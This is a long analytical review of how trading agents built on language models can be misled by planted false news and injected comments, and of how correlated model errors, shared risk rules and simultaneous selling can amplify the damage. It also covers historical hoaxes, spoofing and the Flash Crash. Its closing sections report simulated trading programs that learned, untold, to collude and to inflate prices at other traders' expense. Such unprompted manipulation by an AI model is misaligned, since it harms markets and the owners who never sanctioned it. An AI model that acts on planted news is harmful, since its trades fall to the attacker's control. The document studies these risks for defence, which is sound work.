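Better models resist some false evidence, but the improvement is uneven. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest false news items on five stocks. The order changed in 65% of trials with GPT-4o-mini, 44% with the larger GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. Since they picked items that worked well on GPT-4o-mini, these figures don't estimate how often false news in general would succeed.

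GPT-4o and GPT-5 have almost the same total but different weaknesses. GPT-4o never acted on the fabricated indicators, which conflicted with the real ones in its prompt, but it acted on false statements of fact 93% of the time. GPT-5 acted on the fabricated indicators 60% of the time and on the false facts 43% of the time. It ignored false facts about the two stocks it didn't own but often acted on those about the three it did. Each indicator figure comes from only 15 trials.

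In these tests, the planted item came at the end of the news with a label marking it as adversarial. A real attacker wouldn't add that label, so Wang and Saxena tested 12 strong items on four models, both with the label and as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed.

| Model | Changed order, item flagged | Changed order, item blended in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
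| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears immune in the first column because it discounted text that the test had marked as suspect. A benchmark that flags its attacks measures whether a model heeds a warning, not whether it can recognise a false report. A broker relying on the flagged scores could choose Sonnet 4.6 believing that false news doesn't affect it, although the blended version changed its order almost half the time. Sonnet 4.6 was still the least affected of the four models. The item's position changed along with its label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5's 45% comes from flagged items, so it may be too low.

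More recent models also sold on false news. In the companion paper, Wang and Saxena gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a holding of 300 shares, recent prices and, in half the cases, an unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the report, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. They sold all or nearly all of the shares each time. Without the report, Luna never traded. So a false report can work without a source, although the regulator's name may have made this one more credible.

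The companion paper also replays hoaxes that moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. When another company's name replaced Emulex's, all three models sold every time. The models differed on two other hoaxes, the fake Associated Press tweet of 2013 about explosions at the White House and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of trials, while Luna held in 318 of 324, nearly always answering that the news needed confirmation. Luna's caution evidently depends on the kind of news, since it didn't extend to a company press release.

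Those figures for the tweet come from a version that replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and when it didn't sell, it usually identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini apparently recognized the event instead of judging the claim, and recognition won't help against a new hoax.

Neither paper tested the strongest models available in December 2026, and the agents couldn't look anything up before answering. Luna's requests for confirmation suggest that an agent that could search for a second source might do considerably better, as long as the second source hadn't copied the first.

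### Why other studies report different figures

Other researchers have attacked trading agents by putting false content in the news they read, but the results are hard to compare with the 62%. The results differ largely because of how blunt the false content was, what the researchers counted as success and how much access they gave the attacker.

The attacker in *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed a Bitcoin-trading agent's decisions only 26.67% of the time, even though it had more access than someone who can only post. It could adapt its false news to the agent's earlier responses and alter part of the agent's prompt. But that news consisted of small edits to real articles, such as a different tone or a changed figure, which had to stay close to the original and get past a detector. An article edited this way gives an agent far less reason to trade than a report of an arrest.

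Liu and colleagues also tested a small sample, 60 days from 2023, so 26.67% is 16 changed decisions. The weakest of three rival methods changed 9. Giving the agent a summary of past price movements reduced the 16 to 11. The attack lowered the agent's return only from 23.5% to 22.3%, and all three rival methods raised it, so the number of changed decisions is a poor measure of financial harm.

Some of the high figures measure a step before the agent places an order. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways that a human reader can't see. When they swapped letters in a company's name for lookalikes, FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, failed to match 99% of the headlines to the right stock. Invisible extra words reversed FinBERT's judgement of whether a headline was good or bad news 66% of the time, and GPT-5's 43%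 of the time. The lookalike letters hide true news from the agent. Software can defeat them by restoring the normal letters, but this doesn't help against a false sentence written in ordinary text.

Rizvani and colleagues then measured how these errors affected the returns of a trading system that combined the model's reading of the news with a separate price forecast. Without an attack, the system returned 19.2% over 14 months. An attack on a single day reduced that by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and by 17.7 at worst, because one wrong trade changed how much money was available for later ones. They also surveyed 27 financial technology workers, 24 of whom thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a wrong trade.

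*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one month of trading in about 100 large US stocks and measured agents' returns and risk. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 11.59% with genuine news and 7.81% with no news, but only 5.26% with fake news.

A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% when it was fed fake news. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed sequence partly protected it from the attack. That is plausible, since this agent kept only 27% of its capital invested and spread it widely. But they don't report what it earned with genuine news, and in their other experiments it earned about 1% when nobody interfered, so the 5.83% is weak evidence that it resisted the false reports.

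The largest loss in *TradeTrap* was 61%, after the attacker falsified the fixed-sequence agent's view of which shares it held. This attack, like most others in the paper, requires access inside the operator's system. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), a study of teams of trading agents, similarly distinguishes attackers who can tamper only with data from those who control one of the agents. It warns that success rates from attackers with different access don't show which part of a system is weakest. They also don't show which attack is most likely. An intruder who can rewrite an agent's records may do more damage to one account, but far more people can post a false report, and the same post can reach every agent that reads the feed.

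## Why many agents make the same mistake at once

The damage that a false report does to a market depends on how many agents it fools at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a probability of 0.1 of acting on a false report. If their errors are independent, about 100 will act on it, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so even 150 would be very unlikely. If the agents always make the same errors, all 1,000 will act on about one false report in ten, and none will act on the rest. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 300. Testing agents individually would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

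Most real groups lie somewhere between. If r is the average correlation between two agents' errors, the standard deviation is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r])

where N is the number of agents and p is the probability that each one errs. A correlation of just 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 9.5 to about 95, because it applies to each of nearly 500,000 pairs. The effective number of independent decision-makers is the number of fully independent agents that would produce the same variation in total behaviour:

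N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

Agents can make the same errors because they run on similar models, read the same information, follow the same risk rules or act at the same time. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is r = 0.1, averaging the answers of 1,000 agents reduces error only about as much as averaging those of 10 independent agents.

### Similar models

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, data or rules. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, each of two firms either ranks job candidates itself or uses an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire one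 person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose two firms hire in turn from the same three candidates, only one of whom is good. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is also available to the other firm. A firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm does so 65%, 22% and 13% of the time. Whatever the other firm does, each firm is more likely to hire the good candidate if it uses the algorithm. But if both use it, they hire its top two choices, and one of them gets the good candidate 87% of the time. If both use their own rankings, that rises to 89%, because the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently.

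The loss is small here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in this kind of hiring, when each firm chooses the source of advice that is best for itself, the firms together achieve at least half the best possible total. The proof requires every ranking to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A doctored ranking can break that condition, and if rankings can be wrong far more often than right, the loss has no fixed limit.

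Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics exaggerate the problem. They argue, among other things, that a fixed number of jobs goes to the same number of people whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This is less reassuring for trading agents, since nothing fixes how many of them can sell on the same afternoon. They are more convinced by the objection that a monoculture loses the information that several different algorithms would have supplied. Combining those algorithms into one could recover that information, though they doubt whether this is practical.

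Agents that run on models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that companies sharing models and training data would tend to fail the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the errors of 349 models in one collection of test results and 71 in another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second, roughly double the baseline or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

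Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each order that could be explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. When they compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models, the more capable pairs matched more closely. Averaging what remained over more models could remove only about half of its variance, which fell from 0.021 for one model to a floor of 0.010.

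That remaining behaviour isn't all error. The scenarios also varied the recent price trend and analysts' views, so two models that sensibly gave weight to the same analyst would count as correlated.

Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider and conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause. Their evidence is thin, because at most four of the 21 pairs could share a provider (the paper lists two models from each of four companies). The much larger comparison of test answers did find that models from the same developer agree more.

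### The same information

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging even a very large number of forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging 1.3 independent ones, compared with five at a correlation of 0.2.

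*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models on events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events. Their errors were more alike on events they couldn't have read about in training, which include any event a manipulator has just invented.

Correlated forecast errors don't always mean shared mistakes, because the error depends on the outcome as well as the forecast. Two people who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads have perfectly correlated errors, though both forecasts are right. This problem affects models and humans alike, so the difference between their error correlations is better evidence of shared mistakes than the models' correlation alone.

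The pattern also appears when agents bet against each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten agents in a simulated betting market. If they had erred independently at their average rate of 44%, all ten would have been wrong on about one question in 3,700. Instead, the results clustered at all ten right or all ten wrong. Wang and Saxena report that the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

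Similarity among agents is useful when the information they share is accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models received a noisy estimate of this value and traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The more language models there were in the market, the more closely the price followed the true value.

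Ross and colleagues then showed every model eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. When the comments were neutral, all orders from the three models pushed the price towards the true value. When the comments claimed the estimate was too high, the share fell to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

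This was an extreme test, because none of the comments disagreed. They also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment mixed information injection with prompt injection. Each market used only one language model, so the experiment did not test how much a mixture of models would have helped.

### How many independent investors a million clients amount to

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a formula for agents that manage many clients' savings using a few companies' models. It needs three quantities:

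- h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's personal circumstances.
- ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to the models of all providers.
- H is the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider, which equals the sum of the providers' squared market shares.

Two clients of the same provider differ only in the personal part, so their agents' views have a correlation of 1 − h. Two clients of different providers share only what is common to all models, so the correlation is (1 − h)ρ. The average over all pairs is therefore

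r = (1 − h)[H + (1 − H)ρ] = (1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

As the number of clients grows, N/[1 + (N − 1)r] approaches 1/r, so the effective number of independent decision-makers tends to

1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

With h = 0.4 and ρ = 0.48, the results are as follows.

| Market for models | H | Average correlation r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares as in consumer chatbot use | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
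| Shares as in business spending on models | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| Countless tiny providers | 0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

In the first case, ten clients amount to about 1.8 independent investors, and a million amount to only 2.0. Splitting the market among a very large number of providers would raise the figure to only 3.5, because the models would still have a part in common.

The inputs are less certain than the algebra. The first value of H is based on one company's 80.5% share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which doesn't measure who manages money. Kohli takes ρ from the floor that Ross and colleagues found, and h is an assumption. If personal circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation instead of 40%, the 2.0 would rise to 6.1.

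The formula also describes ordinary differences of opinion, not a new error added by a manipulator. To study such an error, Kohli simulated agents trading 20 large US shares and made some of the agents too pessimistic for five days, as a corrupted data feed might. When the error affected one provider's agents, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it served 10%. Kohli reports that the largest effect was about 5.7 times the smallest.

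When the pessimism reached every provider's agents, the market fell by about 1.2% with one dominant provider and 1.3% with ten equal ones. A false headline in a feed that everyone reads is closer to this case, so having more providers would give little protection.

But Kohli's simulated agents follow simple rules and don't read headlines. Kohli adds the same pessimism to all their forecasts. Real models can react differently to the same text, as they did to the fake White House tweet in Wang and Saxena's tests. A mixture of models could therefore weaken some hoaxes, though not one like the fake Emulex press release, which worked on every model tested.

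### Shared rules and simultaneous selling

Without false information, similar opinions did less harm in Kohli's simulation than the formula might suggest. When agents held 1% of the market, their trading caused a five-day fall of more than 0.62% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 2.16% when they held 15%, but it didn't rise when clients were concentrated among fewer providers. Among agents with strong views, it was 1.44% with a single provider and 2.05% when every agent's view was independent.

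An agent that comes to prefer one share usually sells another to pay for it. Shared opinions therefore move money between shares without much effect on the market as a whole. Automatic risk rules can affect the whole market because they make an agent reduce all its holdings. In the simulation, half of the agents cut their holdings when prices became too volatile, and 30% halved theirs when a client's portfolio had fallen more than 15% from its peak. The agents all watched the same prices, so many of them sold at the same time.

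Kohli concludes that shared views cause crowding in single shares, while synchronised rules cause market-wide selling. The evidence for the claim about rules is stronger, and Kohli's tests of remedies support that claim. Stronger views did raise the distortion of single share prices from 3.90% to 4.85%, but spreading clients across more providers did not clearly change it.

Such selling predates language models. In October 1987, $60 billion to $90 billion of investors' money was covered by "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell.

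When agents act matters, as well as the rules they follow. Kohli compared the agents with an older type of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients. The always-on agents caused falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large. The size of this effect is uncertain because each figure comes from only three simulated economies. Agents that react to news could be even more closely synchronised. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents all place their orders within one decision cycle.

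Selling by rule can also cause more selling. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by another κ%, those sales trigger more, and the total fall is

first fall × (1 + κ + κ² + …) = first fall / (1 − κ)

With κ = 0.5, a 1% fall grows to 2%, and with κ = 0.8 it grows to 5%. If κ reaches 1, the fall never stops. The value of κ rises when agents hold more of the market, when more of their money is under such rules, when the rules make them sell more sharply, and when sales move the price more easily.

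This feedback was weak in the simulation. In the main version, each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, so the falls die out. A harsher version removed that effect and gave every agent a risk rule, but Kohli still estimated κ at no more than 0.06, enough to turn a 1% fall into a 1.06% fall. In this model, then, most of the danger comes from agents selling at the same time rather than from one round of selling setting off the next.

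Kohli also replayed seven real market falls with simulated agents holding 10% of the market.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, near-collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 points deeper |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper |
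| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 points deeper |
| 2020, Covid | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | 0.2 points shallower |

The effects in 2018 and 2022 are within the margin of error. Agents did the most damage in 2020, when prices fell fast and their rules made them sell during the fall. In 2008, they sold early and bought again as volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point. The replays leave out any investor who might have bought cheaply from the agents or sold ahead of them, so the 8.6-point figure could be too high or too low.

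None of these replays involved a manipulator. But the risk rules respond to prices, so an outsider who can move prices could trigger the rules without misleading any model about the news.

### Identical agents that disagree

Even agents with the same model and prompt don't always act alike. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran 30 simulated investors on DeepSeek R1 with the randomness setting at zero. Each investor could withdraw its money from a fund or wait. Withdrawals forced the fund to sell assets at a loss, which left less for those who waited.

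All 30 investors withdrew when the fund's prospects were poor, and all 30 waited when they were good. When prospects were middling, waiting was profitable only if enough others waited too, and the investors split. Some waited because they expected the others to wait. Others withdrew, either because they assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave, or because they were preparing for the worst. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs, which were enough to change which of several defensible lines of reasoning the model followed.

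The investors came to reason alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects instead of the exact figure. In one case, all 30 expected the others to withdraw if their estimates fell below a certain threshold. Sixteen withdrew and 14 waited, but only because their estimates differed.

Agents that share a model therefore seem most likely to act alike when the information clearly favors one action, such as selling a company's shares after a report of fraud there. In the fund experiment, a public warning might have ended the split by giving every investor a reason to expect withdrawals, but Anand and colleagues didn't test this.

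Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which would have hidden much of this disagreement. Their correlations describe how each model typically behaves, so two individual agents would probably match less closely. Kohli's estimate of 2.0 independent investors may be too low for the same reason.

Anand and colleagues also tested programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error, and these acted together far more. When the fund sometimes paid nothing, nearly all of them learned to withdraw, even when waiting paid better on average whatever the others did. Each zero lowered a program's estimate of what waiting would pay, and the program then waited too rarely to correct that estimate. The programs made the same mistake because they learned from bad luck in the same way, with no language model or false report involved.

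### What real trading data could add

The test answers and the Polymarket forecasts show how real models err, but the evidence for market effects all comes from simulations. Kohli notes that large-scale data on agents' orders do not yet exist. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, finds a lack of studies on the combined effect of many agents on a market.

In June 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents. Brokers with many agent accounts could help answer them. Kohli shows how to calculate the effective number from daily totals of agents' trades, after adjusting each client's trades for their usual size, without revealing what any one client bought or sold.

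## Automated trading: false news, fake orders and self-feeding falls

Trading software reacted to false information years before brokers allowed language-model agents. Most of it followed fixed rules or learned by trial and error, so it was less flexible than an agent that reads and reasons. But it traded in real markets, where an outsider could influence it through the news, the order book (the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell) or the price.

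### A false report from a genuine account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. This is the hoax that Wang and Saxena later replayed to language models. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) puts the post at 1:07:50 pm, New York time. According to *Tweeting Triggers Turmoil* (2013), the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell about 1%, from 14,698 to 14,556, by 1:10 and regained the full loss by 1:17. The Associated Press (2013) issued its denial at 1:12.

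The hoax also pushed oil down and gold and the dollar up, the Press Herald reported. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the fall in share prices took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, a broader index of US shares. Prices recovered within ten minutes, so the people who lost money were those who sold near the bottom. Someone who sold $1 million of shares at 1:10 and bought them back at 1:17 would have ended up about $10,000 worse off.

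Nobody has established how much of the selling came from software that read the post. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) attributes the first sales to a program that searched news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Programmers and traders thought a fairly small firm might have run the program, but two weeks after the hoax regulators still hadn't identified a firm. Gandel thinks many trading computers probably read the post but doubts they started the fall. R&D World, reporting on a study of the episode, says nobody knows for sure what caused the fall.

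People were also reading Twitter, and they shared the post 4,000 times in under five minutes. A few early sales could also have lowered prices enough to set off programs that never read the news. The price record can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show how many news-reading programs acted on the false report. The episode does show that such a report can move a whole market within three minutes.

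Checking where the report came from would not have helped much, because it did come from the AP's account. A second source would have helped, though the White House needed a few minutes to respond. The Dow reached its low two minutes before the AP's statement, so by then some traders had evidently begun to doubt the report or had heard a denial elsewhere.

A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility for the hoax, and in 2016 American prosecutors charged two of its alleged members over it. Nobody has shown that the hackers traded on the hoax. On the public evidence, their motive was sabotage or propaganda.

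### Fake orders

An order book shows how many contracts traders are offering to buy or sell at each price. If there are far more offers to buy than to sell, the price is somewhat more likely to rise, so many trading programs watch the balance. A trader can exploit this by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel so that others misread supply or demand.

The trial of Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the American anti-spoofing law of 2010, showed how this works. Suppose Coscia wanted to sell a few contracts slightly above the current price. His program placed that small order, then several large orders to buy. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand and raised their bids until somebody bought his contracts. The program then cancelled the large orders, usually within a fraction of a second, and did the same in reverse to buy the contracts back at a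 lower price. On the main Chicago exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks in 2011 and received a three-year prison sentence.

Suppose the order book holds genuine orders to buy 1,000 contracts and to sell 1,000. If a spoofer adds orders to buy another 500, buy orders make up 60% of the book. A program that buys when this share reaches 60% is following a sensible rule, because the share usually reflects genuine demand. Checking the source of the orders wouldn't protect the program either. The exchange can confirm who placed each order and that it is binding until its owner cancels it, but not that the spoofer has no intention of trading.

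In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman simulated a market to see how fake orders affect different kinds of trader. Some of their traders ignored the order book and set prices from their own estimates of the asset's value. Others learned from the book, using recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price would trade, then choosing the price with the best expected profit. Wang and Wellman looked for mixes of strategies in which no trader would gain much by switching to another strategy. When nobody placed fake orders, learning from the book worked well in a range of markets.

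When Wang and Wellman added a spoofer, it could push prices in its intended direction by misleading the traders who learned from the order book. When the traders chose their strategies again, knowing that a spoofer was present, fewer of them learned from the book, and the traders' total gains generally fell.

Fake orders can directly mislead only the traders that read the order book, so a spoofer's influence depends on how many traders read it. As more of them stop, spoofing moves the price less, which makes the book more useful again to those that still read it. In most of the simulated markets, enough traders kept using the book for spoofing to keep working, because each of them would have lost more by ignoring the genuine orders than by sometimes believing the fake ones.

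Wang and Saxena's trading agent didn't see an order book, so spoofing could influence an agent like that only by moving the price first.

### How a large sale became the Flash Crash

Outsiders can set off automated selling without placing fake orders. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when, at 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the official report by the two American market regulators, the program took no account of price or time and finished within about 20 minutes.

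A seller might reasonably expect this rule to be cautious, since it sells quickly only when many others are trading. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, not how many lasting buyers there are. If B is the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times, the program settles at a selling rate per minute of

S = 0.09 × B / (1 − 0.09 × m)

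With B at 10,000 contracts and m at 1, the program sells about 990 a minute. If traders resell each contract until it has changed hands six times (m = 6), the rate roughly doubles to 1,960, even though no more lasting buyers have arrived. If m exceeds about 11, the rate keeps rising. This simplified calculation shows how the program could treat resales of its own contracts as if they were healthy demand.

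Fast automated traders bought many of the first contracts. They usually resell within seconds or minutes and avoid holding much. By 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and they started to sell, competing with the fund's program. The contract's price fell about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves while the price fell another 1.7%.

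At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The sale alone therefore can't explain the fall. The sale did the most damage when other traders were also selling and few were willing to buy.

The fall spread to individual shares as traders and their software withdrew. The Dow, already down about 300 points for the day, lost roughly another 600 in five minutes, then regained most of that over the next 20 minutes. Some shares traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those shortly before.

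The exchange operator, CME, objected that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's trading. But the fund sold about 35,000 of them in the 13 minutes before the pause, and its share of the whole day's volume doesn't measure the effect of those sales. As prices fell, the fast traders kept buying and reselling quickly, as they had on the previous three days. That strategy works only when somebody else wants to hold the contracts.

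### How much Navinder Sarao contributed

The official report on the crash didn't mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities accused him of contributing to it by spoofing the same futures contract.

Sarao's program placed several large sell orders a little above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to be filled. On the day of the crash, it ran for more than two hours. The authorities calculated that the orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. Traders who took them as genuine would have expected lower prices and bought less, leaving fewer buyers for the fund's contracts.

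But Sarao turned the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. He had used similar methods on other days without causing a crash. The fund's orders were genuine and worth more than 20 times as much as his. A simulation of the market can produce a similar crash from large sell orders and the conditions of that afternoon, without any bad news.

Neither side of this argument rules out that Sarao's fake orders had a small effect. Fake orders can discourage buyers for some time after a trader cancels them, and a market already short of buyers may need only a small push to fall. It is much harder to show that the crash wouldn't have happened without Sarao. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and neither charge required proof that he caused the crash. In January 2020, after he had helped the authorities with other cases, a judge sentenced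 him to time already served and a year of home confinement.

The Flash Crash shows that automated traders following ordinary rules can amplify a shock, but it is weak evidence that an outsider can steer them deliberately. The fund wanted protection and ended up selling at low prices. Sarao wanted to mislead other traders for small, repeated profits, but nobody has shown that he sought a crash or could have predicted one.

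### Trading programs that learn to hold back

A trader with enough money can move the price without fake orders, just by buying or selling. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies what happens when several programs learn to do this profitably. Each round of its simulated market involves a new asset. A few programs know what the asset is worth and decide how much to trade. The other participants are noise traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore news but buy more when the price is lower, and a market maker that sets the price.

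In a simplified case, two programs receive accurate information that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 units they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each maximises its own immediate profit, each buys 4,000 units. The price rises by $8, so each program makes $4 a unit, or $16,000. If each bought only 3,000, the price would rise by $6 and each would make $18,000.

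Either program could then cheat. If one bought 4,500 units while the other bought 3,000, the price would rise by $7.50 instead of $6, and the cheat would make $20,250, a gain of $2,250. The other program can't see that order, but it can see the larger price rise. If both then go back to buying 4,000 for two rounds, the cheat loses $4,000 of later profit, more than it gained. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because an unexpectedly large price movement triggers the punishment.

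Dou and colleagues' traders learned this strategy on their own through Q-learning, the simple form of trial and error that Anand and colleagues also tested. Each program keeps a table of what each trade has tended to earn in each situation, which includes the previous round's price and value. At first the programs trade mostly at random, and large orders seem best. As they all start placing large orders, those orders earn less. The programs still occasionally try smaller orders, which now earn more after a round with only a moderate price movement. Since small orders produce moderate price movements, the pattern sustains itself. After a larger movement, the programs return to large orders.

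This works only when the programs can tell enough from the price about what the others did. That requires little random trading and many investors who ignore news. If random trades often move the price by several dollars, $7.50 is no longer a sign of cheating.

Yet the programs also earned unusually high profits in noisy markets, because they overreacted to bad luck, as the programs in Anand and colleagues' fund experiment did. If random traders buy just as a program places a large buy order, the price jumps, the order does badly, and the program stops placing similar orders. All the programs end up trading too cautiously, which Dou and colleagues call collusion through "artificial stupidity".

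Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that the programs' profits were above the competitive level when noise was low or high, but not in between. In both cases, the price reflected less of what the programs knew. In the simplified example, when the programs hold back, the price moves only halfway to the asset's true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

### Trading programs that learn to inflate a price

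Q-learning programs of this kind react to past results. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes later work with Goldstein and Ji on programs that also plan. These programs account for how a trade will change the situations they face later, so they can accept a poor price now if it sets up a better opportunity.

The market in this work has three important groups. The planning programs act as the few informed speculators, who know what the asset is worth. Positive-feedback traders buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs bet that prices will return to the asset's true value, but they can't correct every pricing error because they can only trade a limited amount.

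The speculators can profit by buying together, waiting for the positive-feedback traders to follow, and then selling. Suppose two speculators buy a total of 10,000 shares, and every 1,000 shares bought or sold moves the price by $1. The price rises from $100 to $110, and they pay an average of $105 per share. Positive-feedback traders then buy 6,000 shares while arbitrageurs sell 2,000, raising the price to $114. As the speculators sell their 10,000 shares, the price falls to $104. They receive an average of $109 per share and together make $40,000.

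In this example, the profit is

X × λ × (F − A)

where X is the number of shares the speculators buy and later sell, λ is the price change per share traded, F is the number of shares the positive-feedback traders buy, and A is the number the arbitrageurs sell. If F were 2,000 and A were 6,000, the speculators would lose $40,000. The scheme pays only if the traders who follow the price outweigh those who bet against it. This simple formula leaves out much of the full model, but it helps explain why Dou and colleagues' programs manipulate prices when positive-feedback trading is strong.

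Dou points to two obstacles. First, a speculator has a reason to break the plan once the price is high. In the example, each holds 5,000 shares when the price reaches $114. The first to sell receives an average of $111.50 a share and the second $106.50, a difference of $25,000 in total. Each therefore wants to sell early, and if both expect that, they may never start buying. Second, punishment is weak when no large bubble forms, so a speculator that fails to play its part may lose little.

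The programs overcame both obstacles in the simulations. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, they learned to trade together to inflate the price and then unwind their positions. They also learned to push a price too low and profit as it recovered. The rules they learned combined price triggers in a more complicated way than in the earlier work.

In one path Goldstein describes, the asset's value actually rises. The planning programs push the price well above the new value and then bring it back down, at the expense of traders who follow the trend. Programs that only react to past results don't produce this pattern.

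| | Reactive programs | Planning programs |
|---|---|---|
| What they learn | To trade less on what they know | To buy or sell too much together, then reverse |
| Effect on the price | It reflects too little of the news | It overshoots, then falls or rises back |
| Main condition | Informative prices, or learning that overreacts to bad luck | Strong positive-feedback trading |
| Main risk | Less competition and less accurate prices | Sudden reversals and greater volatility |

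The planning result is closer to the problem of steering many compliant agents. The positive-feedback traders do what their owners asked when they buy a rising share, and the rise is real. The speculators can change the price these traders all watch, though they don't control the traders themselves. But the manipulators here are also AI agents, and their owners told them only to make money, so an owner could benefit from the manipulation without knowing about it.

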